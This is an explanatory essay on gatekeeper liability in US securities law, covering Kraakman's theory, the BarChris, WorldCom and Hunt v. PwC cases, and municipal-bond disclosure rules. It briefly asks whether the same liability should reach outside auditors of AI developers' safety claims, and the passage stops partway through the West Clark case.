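# Gatekeeper liability for past misstatements, and whether it should reach external auditors of AI safety claims

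## What is a gatekeeper, and why hold it liable for someone else's statement?

A gatekeeper is an outside party whose approval or cooperation a company needs or wants, and who can stop misconduct by withholding it. Gatekeeper liability makes that party legally responsible for a false statement that someone else made and that the gatekeeper approved or helped bring to market. The standard example is the auditor. In the legal survey *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) adds investment banks, securities lawyers and credit rating agencies, and notes that scholars have never agreed on who belongs on the list. Most of the law developed around the sale of shares and bonds. It is now also relevant to artificial intelligence because Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028.

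Lehman Brothers is a typical case. Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms, approved the investment bank's financial reports in the years before the bank failed in September 2008. Once bankrupt, Lehman could not fully compensate its investors. *Lehman suit shreds auditors' teflon coating* (Barr, 2010) reported that New York's attorney general was pursuing a civil suit against the auditor in December 2010. Ernst & Young had not run Lehman's business, but it had approved the reports and was still solvent.

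Lehman was the issuer, which is the company or public body that sells securities, such as shares and bonds, and makes the disclosures about them. An underwriter is an investment bank that buys securities from an issuer to resell to investors, or arranges their sale. An auditor examines the issuer's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present its position fairly. Underwriters and auditors can both become liable for a material misstatement, which is a false or misleading statement or omission that a reasonable reader would consider important to a decision. For an omission, American courts ask whether the missing fact would have significantly changed the total mix of information available to a reasonable investor.

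An auditor is responsible for the accuracy of a company's financial statements, not for the success of its business. KPMG audited Whittman-Hart, a company that bought another firm, US Web, shortly before the market for internet companies collapsed. In *Maxwell v. KPMG* (2008), a federal appeals court described KPMG's duty as protecting creditors and investors from harm caused by material errors in the financial statements, a duty that did not extend to protecting them from a disastrous acquisition.

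Laws differ in how much fault a plaintiff must prove. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for a harmful result regardless of the care it took. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Scienter, the hardest of the three to prove, means intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness about the truth. The standard can decide a case, as it did in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). As Judge Moran recounted in a later case on similar facts, the man behind the alleged fraud had bankrupted his company and killed himself, so the investors sued the auditors. They alleged negligence, but the Supreme Court held that the main US rule against securities fraud requires scienter.

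### Kraakman's four conditions

Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard, gave the theory its standard form in two papers of 1984 and 1986. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. Such people include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers under proposals to punish the hiring of illegal immigrants. Kraakman called this approach third-party enforcement because it recruits a wrongdoer's business contacts to do some of the policing. Gatekeepers are the contacts who can disrupt the misconduct by refusing to take part, without having to report anyone. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, compared this power to an employer's threat to dismiss a reckless employee.

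Liability of this kind costs money and catches people who did not start the wrong, so Kraakman set four conditions for imposing it:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoer deter too little.
2. Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or inadequate.
3. Gatekeepers can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

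The argument that penalties on the issuer deter too little is strongest when the issuer is about to fail. Threatening a company with damages it will never be able to pay has little force, and the threat may not reach the people who decide what to publish. Kraakman cites work by Jennifer Arlen and William Carney (1992) on senior managers who release false information to protect their jobs. If bankruptcy is near, those managers may soon lose their jobs anyway, so liability on the firm may barely affect them. Liability on the firm also takes money from one group of innocent investors to pay another. By contrast, an auditor or underwriter usually expects to be in business next year and has assets to lose.

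Prevention is harder to establish. An honest auditor who refuses to sign achieves little if the client can quickly hire another who will. Kraakman concluded that a gatekeeper's power to prevent misconduct, especially deliberate misconduct, depends heavily on how easily wrongdoers can bypass the honest gatekeepers. A law that makes approval compulsory stops clients from doing without an auditor, but not from shopping for a lenient one. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), an economic model of how gatekeepers advise and veto, also points out that their effectiveness is often unclear because they do not control the people whose conduct they are supposed to restrain.

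Some frauds are too well hidden for a gatekeeper to detect at reasonable cost. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Frank Partnoy (2001) cites Aurora Foods, where managers allegedly fooled the auditors by disabling their accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Detecting this would have been expensive for any gatekeeper, and Partnoy thought that money spent on detection, or on litigating the auditors' responsibility afterwards, would have done society almost no good. Honest companies also bear some of the costs. If auditors cannot tell honest clients from fraudulent ones, Langenbucher explains, they charge everyone a fee that reflects the average risk of fraud, and some honest companies may decide to stay out of the market.

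A badly designed liability rule can discourage firms from looking for wrongdoing. Arlen argued in 1994 that a firm which is strictly liable for its employees' crimes may monitor them less than it should, because whatever it finds makes its own conviction more likely. Kraakman extended the point to civil liability and suggested a negligence rule as one remedy, since a firm can then protect itself by monitoring properly. He was writing about employers, but the worry plausibly applies to auditors too, because their working papers can become evidence against them. Partnoy prefers strict liability for an agreed share of the issuer's damages, a proposal that John Coffee, another law professor, criticised in 2004.

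### Is reputation enough?

The condition about private incentives is the most disputed. If concern for its reputation already keeps a gatekeeper careful, liability adds costs but little benefit.

In an example from Partnoy, an issuer offers securities that it says are worth $50, but buyers do not believe it. A gatekeeper whom they trust confirms the value, so they pay $50. If the securities turn out to be worth $25, the buyers have lost half their money and will trust the gatekeeper less next time. A gatekeeper with hundreds of clients depends on that trust, while an issuer that sells securities only once may not care about keeping it.

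Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the best-known judicial statement of this view in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (Easterbrook, 1990). The case concerned Continental Illinois, a bank that needed some $2 billion of public money to survive in the 1980s. Two investors sued its auditor, Ernst & Whinney (later Ernst & Young), alleging that the bank had been too slow to set money aside for bad loans. They claimed that its reserves were at least $600 million short and that it had understated its net credit losses by about $4 billion, but they did not identify a single loan that the auditor should have caught. Easterbrook upheld the dismissal of the suit. In his view, an accounting firm owns nothing more valuable than its good name for honesty, and its good name for careful work comes a close second. He reasoned that joining the fraud would have been irrational, because two years of audit fees could not approach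 what the firm would lose if people thought it would hide a client's fraud, and its partners would have borne much of that loss and shared none of the gain.

Easterbrook was deciding whether the complaint gave any reason to infer scienter, and he treated an auditor's self-interest as evidence against a deliberate cover-up. That doesn't show that reputation makes auditors careful enough, because an auditor with no wish to deceive anyone can still do sloppy work. Partnoy cites a 1988 article in which Victor Goldberg went further, arguing that reputation gives auditors enough incentive to detect fraud and that liability to third parties is unnecessary.

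Both versions depend on comparing what the gatekeeper gains from a bad approval with the business it would lose if the truth came out, multiplied by the chance that it does. Easterbrook took the gain to be two years' fees and the loss to be enormous. He did not discuss the chance of exposure, which may be the weakest part of the argument. Langenbucher reports that, for many kinds of gatekeeper, critics doubt that the market can reliably observe a failure even afterwards. A company can collapse after a good audit or survive after a bad one. Easterbrook stressed that only a fraction of financial deteriorations reflects fraud, which is a sound reason not to presume that an auditor lied, but also a reason to doubt that investors can tell which auditors deserve to lose their reputations.

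An auditor that tolerates a client's misstatements can gain much more than an audit fee. One client may pay so much that keeping it matters more than the firm's reputation with everyone else. This can be true for an individual partner or local office even when it isn't for the whole firm. Easterbrook acknowledged that the interests of the people on the Continental audit might have diverged from the firm's, but he thought a cover-up would end their careers. Consulting makes the problem worse because it gives the auditor a second source of income from the client to protect. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of Ernst & Young, conceded in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms* that multi-million-dollar consulting fees could create the appearance of a conflict. He insisted that partners would generally never approve something improper for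 a large fee, because the firm's reputation was too important. Congress was less confident, and it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The act barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit and put the profession under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

The loss may also be smaller than Easterbrook supposed. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* lists large firms that kept important clients after public disgrace. KPMG remained eligible for federal contracts after admitting tax-shelter crimes in 2005 and paying a record fine. The insurer AIG repeatedly rehired PwC, which had settled with AIG's shareholders more than once and missed the build-up of risk that ended in a government takeover. These selected examples cannot show how much business a disgraced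 firm loses on average, but they do show that the loss is not automatic. This is probably partly because very large companies have only a handful of auditors to choose from.

Investors rely on a gatekeeper's approval, but the company buys it, so the gatekeeper also needs the company's good opinion. Eckstein and Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, studied outsiders who vouch for a company's compliance with the law, and found that the corporate insiders who hire them do not necessarily want someone who will get in the way of profits. With such customers, a gatekeeper may benefit from a reputation for being accommodating.

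Making a gatekeeper's approval compulsory gives the gatekeeper more power over its client but less reason to worry about its reputation. Langenbucher observes that reputation works especially well where issuers must obtain certification, because the gatekeeper can then shut a wrongdoer out. But regulation also gives certain gatekeepers valuable rights, which Partnoy calls regulatory licences. A rating agency whose approval the rules require can keep selling it after investors have stopped trusting it. On balance, the reputation argument looks reasonable for a firm with many clients, visible mistakes and no sidelines. Where one of these is missing, Kraakman's requirement that private incentives be inadequate is easier to satisfy.

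### Three ways in which the past matters

"Liability for past misstatements" can refer to three different situations, which raise different legal questions.

When accounts turn out to be false years after an auditor signed them, a court has to judge the auditor by what the auditor knew, or could have found out, at the time. This is difficult because the court already knows that the accounts were false. The DiLeos inferred that fraud must explain the gap between Continental's earlier and later figures. Easterbrook replied, borrowing a phrase from an earlier judge, that there is no "fraud by hindsight".

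Other disclosures are about the past. A city selling bonds may have to state whether it kept its reporting promises over the previous five years. Those five years are a look-back period, a fixed number of past years for which someone must check, disclose or report failures. If the city says it met every deadline but missed one, the statement is false on the day it appears. An underwriter can often discover this by comparing the promises with the filings, so an underwriter who misses it has much less of an excuse than someone who failed to predict a default.

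In the remaining situation, a gatekeeper learns that its own earlier report was mistaken, even though it may have done careful work at the time. The question is whether it must withdraw the report, and whom it must tell while people are still relying on it. According to Easterbrook, US securities law imposes no general duty to speak, and accountants owe no broad duty to "search and sing". He feared that clients would start hiding documents from an auditor who might expose them. That reasoning concerned a client's wrongdoing, and it applies less strongly when the mistake is in the auditor's own published opinion.

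All three can arise with an AI safety claim, meaning a developer's public statement about a model's risks, its safeguards or its compliance with its own safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a safeguard as a technical measure or process designed to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Outsiders generally cannot check whether a safeguard works, because the developer controls the internal test results, the unreleased models and the security arrangements, some of which have to stay secret to prevent theft. Someone with access has to check on their behalf. However, many of the firms now offering to audit AI systems are new, and Langenbucher warns in a summary of her paper that newcomers have no established reputation to put at risk, which gives them a rational incentive to issue overly favourable certificates.

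## How does the due diligence defence work for underwriters and auditors?

The investors in *Hochfelder* lost because they alleged only negligence and the rule they sued under requires scienter. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives people who buy securities in a public offering an easier route. It makes underwriters and auditors liable for a material misstatement in the offering documents unless they can establish a due diligence defence by proving that they took reasonable care.

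The main offering document is the registration statement, which an issuer files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling securities to the public. It contains the issuer's audited accounts and the prospectus that investors receive. Courts judge each defendant by what it believed, and had reason to believe, on the date the registration statement took legal effect.

### Who can sue, and who has to prove what

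Section 11, in the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets anyone who acquired a security sue if the registration statement contained a material misstatement when it took effect, unless the defendant proves that the buyer already knew the truth. The investor does not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless, and usually does not have to prove that they relied on the false statement. However, investors who buy after the issuer has published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months after the effective date must prove that they relied on the registration statement, although they can do so without having read it.

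The possible defendants include the issuer, its directors, everyone else who signed the document, and the underwriters. Experts (accountants, engineers, appraisers and others whose profession gives authority to what they say) can also be liable, but only for the parts they prepared or certified, and only if they consented to being named. Section 7 of the Act requires the issuer to file that consent in writing. An auditor with doubts about the accounts can therefore refuse consent, which prevents the issuer from using the auditor's report in the offering.

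The issuer is strictly liable, but other defendants can avoid liability by proving a defence. One defence is that they resigned before the effective date and told both the issuer and the SEC in writing that they took no responsibility for the document. This requires more than the refusal in Kraakman's theory, because the gatekeeper must also alert the regulator. The more common defence is due diligence. What a defendant must prove depends on whether the false passage rests on an expert's authority, which in most offerings is true only of the audited accounts.

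| Part of the registration statement | What an underwriter must prove | What the auditor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | It did not believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. It need not have investigated. | It investigated reasonably, and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that they were true. |
| Everything else | It investigated reasonably, and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that it was true. | Nothing. It is not liable for parts that it did not prepare or certify. |

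For both defendants, reasonable care is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. The division between the parts of the document that experts are responsible for and the rest spares underwriters from repeating the audit. It also gives them a motive to argue that experts were responsible for as much of the document as possible.

Damages start from the investor's loss. If an investor pays $100 for a bond in the offering and sells it for $60 before suing, the starting figure is $40. If the defendants prove that a slump in the industry caused $15 of that loss, the investor recovers $25. Defendants are generally jointly and severally liable, so the investor can collect the whole sum from whichever defendant can pay it, and that defendant can then seek contributions from the others.

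Section 11(e) caps an underwriter's liability at the total public offering price of the securities it underwrote and distributed. Suppose four banks each sell $25 million of a $100 million bond issue, the bonds become worthless because of false accounts, and all the defences fail. Each bank is liable for at most $25 million, unless it knowingly took a benefit from the issuer that similar underwriters did not share proportionately. Auditors have no equivalent cap, so the auditor in this example could owe the full $100 million, however small its fee.

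### BarChris and the duty to verify

A court first worked out in detail what a reasonable investigation involves 35 years after the Act passed. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, McLean (1968) wrote that he could find no earlier decision directly on the point. BarChris built bowling alleys and had to pay for construction long before its customers paid for the alleys. In May 1961 it raised cash by selling debentures, a type of corporate bond, through eight investment banks led by Drexel. It entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 1962. More than sixty debenture buyers joined a suit against the company, its directors, the banks and its auditor, Peat Marwick, a forerunner of KPMG.

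The worst errors in the prospectus concerned the months just before the sale. BarChris reported $6.9 million of unfilled orders when it had $2.4 million. It overstated its first-quarter sales by about a third. It did not disclose that customers owing more than $1.3 million had fallen behind on their payments, that its officers had lent it money, or that it would use about $1.2 million of the proceeds mostly to pay old debts.

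The audited figures for 1960 were closer to the truth. McLean thought people buying speculative debentures in a fast-growing company would not have cared that earnings per share were 65 cents instead of 75. But he found the balance-sheet errors material, because BarChris had about $1.60 of current assets for each dollar of current liabilities, while the prospectus implied $1.90.

Drexel had done a fair amount of work. Coleman, one of its partners, read about the industry, obtained favourable reports from BarChris's banks, and attended three long meetings about the prospectus with the underwriters' lawyer, Ballard. They asked good questions. Ballard insisted that the order figure be "hard and fast" and not "puffy", and asked whether BarChris might have to take alleys back from customers. Kircher, BarChris's treasurer, gave reassuring answers, several of which were false.

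The underwriters' side barely checked those answers against the company's records. Ballard sent a junior colleague to BarChris's office for one day. The colleague read the directors' minutes and asked for the major contracts, but a company lawyer told him that there was no file of them. The colleague could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. He also learned that nobody had written up the minutes of some executive committee meetings. Kircher dismissed those meetings as routine, and Ballard did not pursue the matter. Kircher's notes recorded a long discussion of customers' arrears and a report that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys without contracts. Anyone who had asked for the contracts behind the order figure could have found that most of the orders were not firm.

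The underwriters argued that they could trust the company's officers and that the prospectus was the company's document, not theirs. McLean rejected both points. He reasoned that officers who want an underwriter's help have reasons to exaggerate, so the two sides' interests partly conflict. And if underwriters could escape liability by repeating what management told them, that liability would give investors no extra protection. He held that underwriters had to make some reasonable attempt to verify the information.

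The judge did not set a fixed amount of checking. Discussing BarChris's own lawyer, who was also a director, he said that requiring an audit would be unreasonable but requiring a check of easily verifiable matters would not. The banks failed to meet even this modest standard. Drexel had delegated factual checks to its lawyers and could not shift the blame to them. The other seven banks had only relied on Drexel, so their defence failed too.

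The defence succeeded for all eight banks on the audited 1960 figures. Some defendants had argued that the entire registration statement carried expert authority because the law firms that prepared it were experts too. McLean held that Peat Marwick was the only expert, and only for the figures it had certified.

### Why the auditor failed too

Peat Marwick had given most of the audit work to Berardi, who was about thirty, was not yet a certified public accountant and had never worked as a senior accountant. He counted a bowling alley called Heavenly Lanes as a completed sale, but BarChris had kept it and was running it through a subsidiary as Capitol Lanes. Berardi never realised that the two were the same place. A ledger card he had not looked at carried both names, and the auditors' own papers mentioned insurance on Capitol's contents and money advanced for operating an alley. McLean found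 the question close but decided against Peat Marwick, because the firm had to prove that its investigation was reasonable and had not done so.

The judge excused errors that a careful auditor could also have made. BarChris's year-end cash included $145,000 that a finance company had paid on condition that BarChris return it within weeks. Berardi had confirmed the balance with the bank, as he should have, and nothing he saw suggested that the payment was conditional. The judge did not expect him to read all the company's correspondence when he had no reason for suspicion.

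The audit covered the year to 31 December 1960, but the registration statement took effect four and a half months later. Since Section 11 tests an auditor's belief on the later date, Peat Marwick also had to review what had happened in between. Accountants called this an S-1 review, and it was much less extensive than a second audit. The firm's written programme for the review met professional standards and included reading the minutes of directors and committees, examining the more important financial records, and asking about bad debts and changes in major contracts.

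Berardi spent 20½ hours on the review and did not follow the whole programme. He compared the March figures with those for December, read the board minutes that BarChris gave him, and questioned the company's controller. He did not know there was an executive committee. He recorded a "tight cash position" but did not discover that BarChris was holding back cheques because its bank account could not cover them. The company's condition had deteriorated so much that the 1960 figures were misleading without an explanation.

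McLean said he was holding accountants to no higher standard than their profession's own. The firm's defence failed because Berardi had skipped steps in its programme, spent too little time, and been "too easily satisfied with glib answers". An auditor can therefore lose its defence even when the accounts were accurate at the time it signed its report, if it misses later events that make them misleading by the effective date.

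McLean ruled on which defendants had failed to prove a defence, but left the amount of damages for later. The defendants blamed the whole loss on the end of the bowling boom. McLean would not accept that argument for all investors together, because some had bought on the first day and others shortly before the bankruptcy. He left causation to be decided individually.

### What underwriters do in practice

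Underwriters review documents and interview management. According to FindLaw's *Underwriter Due Diligence In Securities Offerings*, the interviews help the underwriter understand the business and judge whether managers can achieve their goals, and the underwriter must then independently verify what the managers said. BarChris suggests that underwriters should read all the minutes (including those of committees and subsidiaries), the loan agreements, the contracts behind any figure for orders, and the records of late payments.

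Underwriters also obtain comfort letters, which are private letters from the issuer's auditor about financial information in the offering document, including figures the auditor has not audited. Peat Marwick's letter to the BarChris underwriters stated that it was for their information and was not to be quoted or referred to in the registration statement. McLean held that the investors could not take advantage of any promises in it.

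The auditor consents to the publication of its audit report, but not of its comfort letter. The unaudited figures covered by the letter therefore do not count as statements made on an expert's authority, and the underwriter must still show that it investigated them. A comfort letter can be evidence of that investigation, but it does not give the underwriter the lighter burden that applies to audited accounts.

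Shortly before the sale, and often again before closing, underwriters hold "bring-down calls" to ask management whether anything has changed. The BarChris underwriters' investigation had a gap at this stage, because Coleman made no independent enquiries after becoming a director in April and Ballard did no further checking in the final week. A call can bring the investigation up to date, but it relies on management's answers, so McLean's objection to unverified answers applies to it too.

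### WorldCom and warning signs in audited accounts

BarChris left underwriters fairly safe when they relied on audited accounts. The collapse of WorldCom, a telecommunications company, tested the limits of that protection. Weil's *Worldcom And Beyond* puts the company's two disputed bond offerings at about $5 billion in May 2000 and $11.9 billion in May 2001. In June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had improperly moved more than $3.8 billion of operating costs into its capital accounts, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. The eventual restatement made about $76 billion of adjustments and reduced the company's net equity from roughly $50 billion to minus $20 billion, according to *In re Worldcom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004).

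The underwriters argued that WorldCom's executives had hidden the fraud from almost everyone, including the auditor, Arthur Andersen. They claimed a right to rely on the audited accounts, and on Andersen's comfort letters for the unaudited ones. They also asked the court to consider their long familiarity with the company alongside the work they did on the two offerings. The investors replied that the underwriters had barely investigated and that red flags should have made them question even the audited accounts.

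Proskauer (2005), in a note to clients, quoted Judge Cote as saying that reliance on audited accounts "may not be blind". If there is a red flag about the reliability of those accounts, the underwriter can no longer rely on them without further enquiry. This follows from the statute, under which an underwriter need not investigate audited accounts but must have had no reasonable ground to believe that they were false. A serious red flag may provide such a ground.

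Serious warning signs are harder to define in advance. For the 2001 offering, Cote examined WorldCom's treatment of goodwill and the value of its other assets, the personal finances of its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and its ratio of expenses to revenue. An underwriter can calculate this ratio from published accounts and compare it with competitors'. A company that reports unusually low costs may be efficient or may be hiding expenses, so the underwriter has a reason to ask why they are low.

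Cote granted part of the underwriters' request for a ruling without a trial but "largely denied" it, according to a later decision in the case reproduced by Casemine. The banks then faced a jury trial on whether they had been diligent, and settled.

Citigroup had already agreed to pay $2.575 billion in a settlement that Cote approved in November 2004, a month before her due diligence ruling (Insurance Journal, 2005). Bank of America agreed to pay $460.5 million. The Washington Times (2005) put JPMorgan's payment at $2 billion. Litigation 2005's *Breaking the Banks* (2005) cites a Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan paid $630 million more than it could have settled for ten months earlier. The ruling probably contributed to the increase, but the approaching trial would have put pressure on the bank anyway.

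Andersen went to trial and settled for $65 million after five weeks. PLANSPONSOR's *Arthur Andersen Settles Pension-Led Suit for $65 Million* put the total from all defendants at $6.13 billion. *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, from the investors' lawyers BLB&G, puts it at over $6.15 billion, plus another $38 million from Andersen in 2012. According to Litigation 2005, the auditor and WorldCom's former directors and officers together contributed only about $126 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total.

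These sums are an imprecise measure of what failed due diligence costs, because the class included people who had bought WorldCom shares on the open market as well as buyers of the two bond issues, and some of the claims alleged fraud. The split between the banks and Andersen also does not reflect a court's view of their relative fault. Andersen had largely stopped practising after the Enron scandal, which left the banks as the defendants with money to pay.

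### Hunt v. PwC and the auditor's opinion

An auditor cannot claim that it relied on another expert for the accounts it certified. BarChris therefore suggests that the auditor must defend the quality of its work when those accounts prove materially false. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for an auditor at an earlier stage.

*Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Smith, 2025) concerned the accounts of Bloom Energy, which makes fuel-cell generators. Under one type of contract, Bloom sold a generator to a bank, leased it back and sublet it to a customer. Bloom could record the revenue at the time of the sale if the arrangement was an operating lease, but if it was a capital lease, Bloom had to record the revenue gradually as the customer paid and show a liability to the bank.

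Under one test, a lease counted as a capital lease if it covered at least 75 per cent of the generator's remaining useful life. Bloom's leases typically ran for 6 to 10 years, and it estimated that its generators would last 15 to 21 years, so it treated the leases as operating leases. But if a generator lasted only about 13 years, a 10-year lease would have met this test and been a capital lease.

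PwC audited the accounts for 2016 and 2017 without objecting to this treatment, and Bloom included the audit report in the registration statement for its first public share offering in 2018. While examining a later transaction, PwC noticed a problem it had missed. Bloom reclassified the leases and restated its accounts for 2018 and 2019. It also corrected the 2016 and 2017 accounts, though it considered those corrections immaterial. Its shares fell 13.8 per cent the next day. The investors settled with every defendant except PwC.

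On appeal, the investors no longer argued that PwC's audit report was itself misleading. As Judge Smith understood their case, they argued that PwC was strictly liable for errors in Bloom's 2017 accounts because it had certified them. He rejected this argument because Section 11 gives accountants a due diligence defence, which makes the standard negligence. He added that regulations bar an independent auditor from preparing the accounts it certifies, that management knows the business better, and that strict liability would make audits prohibitively expensive. In passing, he also described directors as strictly liable, but the statute gives everyone except the issuer a defence.

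This much is orthodox, but PwC won because Smith treated its audit report as an opinion and applied *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about opinions in registration statements. PwC had not raised the due diligence defence, and it did not win by proving that it had investigated reasonably.

Section 11 creates liability for untrue statements of fact. In *Omnicare* the Supreme Court contrasted "the coffee is hot", which is a statement of fact, with "I think the coffee is hot", which is an opinion. A sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it later proves wrong. As Smith set out the rule, an opinion can still create liability in three situations:

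- The speaker did not actually hold the opinion.
- The speaker supported it with a fact that was untrue.
- The speaker left out facts, and the omission made the opinion misleading to a reasonable reader.

Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025) notes that the Ninth Circuit had not considered how *Omnicare* applies to auditors before. Smith concluded that an auditor's certification is only an opinion. He relied on PwC's report, which began its conclusion with "In our opinion", and on an SEC regulation that defines certification as examining accounts and reporting on them with an opinion. The investors had not alleged that PwC was insincere, and they had abandoned their arguments about the other exceptions.

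Investors can still bring some claims under those exceptions. PwC stated in its report that it had conducted its audits under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. If an auditor says this after skipping required work, investors could argue that the auditor supported its opinion with an untrue statement of fact. But they would need to make specific allegations about the audit, and they usually have little access to the auditor's papers when they file a complaint.

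Smith also dismissed the case for a separate reason. He held that Bloom's figures for revenue, net loss and net loss per share were themselves opinions, because they depended on judgements about how long newly designed generators would last. This is easier to defend than a rule that every certification is only an opinion, because nobody yet knew the generators' true lifespan. BarChris, by contrast, could know whether it had sold Capitol Lanes without estimating anything.

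Under the broader reasoning, Peat Marwick might have escaped liability for the Capitol Lanes error without justifying Berardi's work, if it sincerely believed the accounts. It is not clear that Smith would go that far. He also relied on the investors' failure to show that PwC had certified untrue facts, which suggests that a plain factual error might lead to a different result.

The investors asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Porritt, Weiss and colleagues, 2026). They objected that Smith had required them to show that PwC lacked reasonable grounds for its belief, when Section 11 makes the accountant prove that it had them. The statute supports them on this point. They also argued that other appeals courts treat restated financial results as false statements of fact, and cited a 2025 Second Circuit decision that a later restatement was enough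 to establish falsity. These are advocates' arguments, and a dispute over how to classify a lease may differ from the errors in the cases they cited.

The burden of proof matters because it affects how early a case can end. A court can usually dismiss a claim about an opinion based on the complaint alone, before the investors have seen how the auditor worked. A due diligence defence normally requires evidence of what the auditor checked, which is how the details of Berardi's 20½ hours came out. On 18 May 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear the case, according to the *Auditor Liability Bulletin* of King & Spalding, a law firm that had represented PwC. That refusal is not an endorsement of Smith's reasoning, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit can still reject it. Within the circuit, an auditor may now be able to defeat a Section 11 claim without producing any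 evidence of its investigation.

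## How did a five-year look-back make municipal-bond underwriters liable?

Cities, school districts and other public bodies borrow money by selling municipal bonds. They do not file registration statements, so Section 11 does not apply to their bonds. *Municipalities Continuing Disclosure Cooperation* explains that a 1975 law, the Tower Amendment, bars the SEC from regulating municipal issuers directly, so the SEC cannot order them to publish more. But it can regulate the underwriters who sell the bonds, and it can sue anyone, including a city, for securities fraud.

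SEC Rule 15c2-12 bars underwriters from selling a municipal bond unless the issuer has promised to keep investors informed. When the issuer next borrows, it must describe any material failure to keep such promises in the previous five years. Many underwriters accepted issuers' descriptions of their own compliance without checking them, and by February 2016 the SEC had charged 72 underwriting firms.

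### What the rule requires

The rule, as the SEC (1989) first adopted it, required underwriters of offerings of $1 million or more to obtain, review and distribute the issuer's official statement, the municipal-bond counterpart of a company's prospectus. An official statement describes the issuer's finances at the time of the sale, but investors may hold the bond for decades. According to FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-23* (1995), amendments that took effect in July 1995 added promises about what the issuer would publish in later years.

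The current text, in the eCFR's *Municipal securities disclosure* (the eCFR is the online version of the federal regulations), creates a sequence of duties:

1. Before buying or selling the bonds, the underwriter must reasonably determine that the issuer has promised bondholders in writing to file financial information every year. The promise must specify the type of information and the date by which the issuer will file it.
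2. The issuer must also promise to report any of 16 kinds of event within ten business days. These include missed payments, changes in its credit rating and emergency withdrawals from its debt reserves. If it misses an annual filing, it must file a notice of that too.
3. When the issuer next sells bonds, the official statement must describe any instance in the previous five years in which it failed to comply, in all material respects, with its earlier promises.
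4. The underwriter must obtain and review a near-final official statement before it bids for, buys, offers or sells the new bonds.

Issuers send their filings to the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB), which writes the rules for municipal bond dealers and publishes the filings on its EMMA website. Hospitals, colleges and other bodies that borrow through a public issuer make the same promises. The rule exempts some offerings, such as bonds in denominations of at least $100,000 sold to no more than 35 sophisticated investors, and its requirements are lighter for borrowers with no more than $10 million of bonds outstanding.

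The rule requires the underwriter to review the official statement but does not say how much it must investigate. The duty to investigate comes mainly from the laws against fraud. In its order against City Securities, an Indiana underwriter, the SEC (2013) relied on an appeals court's reasoning that an underwriter implicitly recommends the bonds it sells. This recommendation implies that the underwriter has a reasonable basis for believing the key representations in the official statement. The SEC expects an underwriter that helps to prepare the statement to enquire into those representations, and has said since 1988 that the issuer's word alone is not enough.

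The due diligence defence under Section 11 puts the burden of proof on the underwriter, but here the SEC has to prove that the underwriter was careless.

The SEC's *In the Matter of West Clark Community Schools* (2013) gives two reasons for the five-year history. An issuer's past record helps investors judge how likely it is to keep its promise to file. An issuer that will have to disclose its failures also has a reason to avoid them.

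### How a missed filing becomes a misstatement

Missing a deadline breaks the issuer's contract with its bondholders, but is not in itself securities fraud. The National Law Review makes this point about the SEC's later enforcement programme, which addressed missed filings only when the issuer then falsely claimed to have complied. An issuer that has missed a deadline can therefore avoid a misstatement by admitting the failure in its next official statement.

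Suppose a city sells bonds in 2008 and promises to file a financial report by 30 June each year. It misses the June 2012 deadline, files that report a year late, and meets every later deadline. In September 2015 it sells new bonds through a different bank. The look-back period for this sale begins in September 2010, so it includes the missed deadline.

If the 2015 official statement describes the late report, it does not mislead investors about it. But if it says that the city complied in all material respects, and a year's delay is material, that claim is false. The city is exposed for making the claim. The 2015 bank is exposed if it sold the bonds without a reasonable basis for believing the claim, even though it never handled the 2008 bonds. The bank that sold the 2008 bonds is not exposed over the late report, because it had to make sure that the city had made the promise but did not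 have to enforce it.

The city borrows again in September 2019. The look-back period now begins in September 2014, after the city filed the late report, so the official statement can truthfully say that the city complied during the previous five years. Neither the city nor the 2019 bank has to mention the old failure. They would still be in trouble if the document said that the city had *never* missed a deadline, because that would be false, and the five-year limit only restricts what the rule requires them to disclose. The 2015 statement is also still false, and the people responsible for it can be sued until the time limit for doing so runs out.

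The 2019 sale would be harder to assess if the city had never filed the 2012 report. The rule does not specify whether a missing report counts as a failure only on its due date or for as long as it stays missing. A cautious underwriter would insist that the city file the report, disclose that it was missing, or do both.

### The first case

West Clark Community Schools, an Indiana school district with about 4,500 pupils, sold $52 million of bonds in March 2005 and promised to file annual reports. In December 2007 it sold another $31 million. City Securities was the sole underwriter both times. The 2007 official statement said that in the previous five years the district had "never failed to comply, in all material respects, with any previous undertakings". The SEC found that the district filed no annual reports between 2005 and 2010, and no notices that it had failed to do so.

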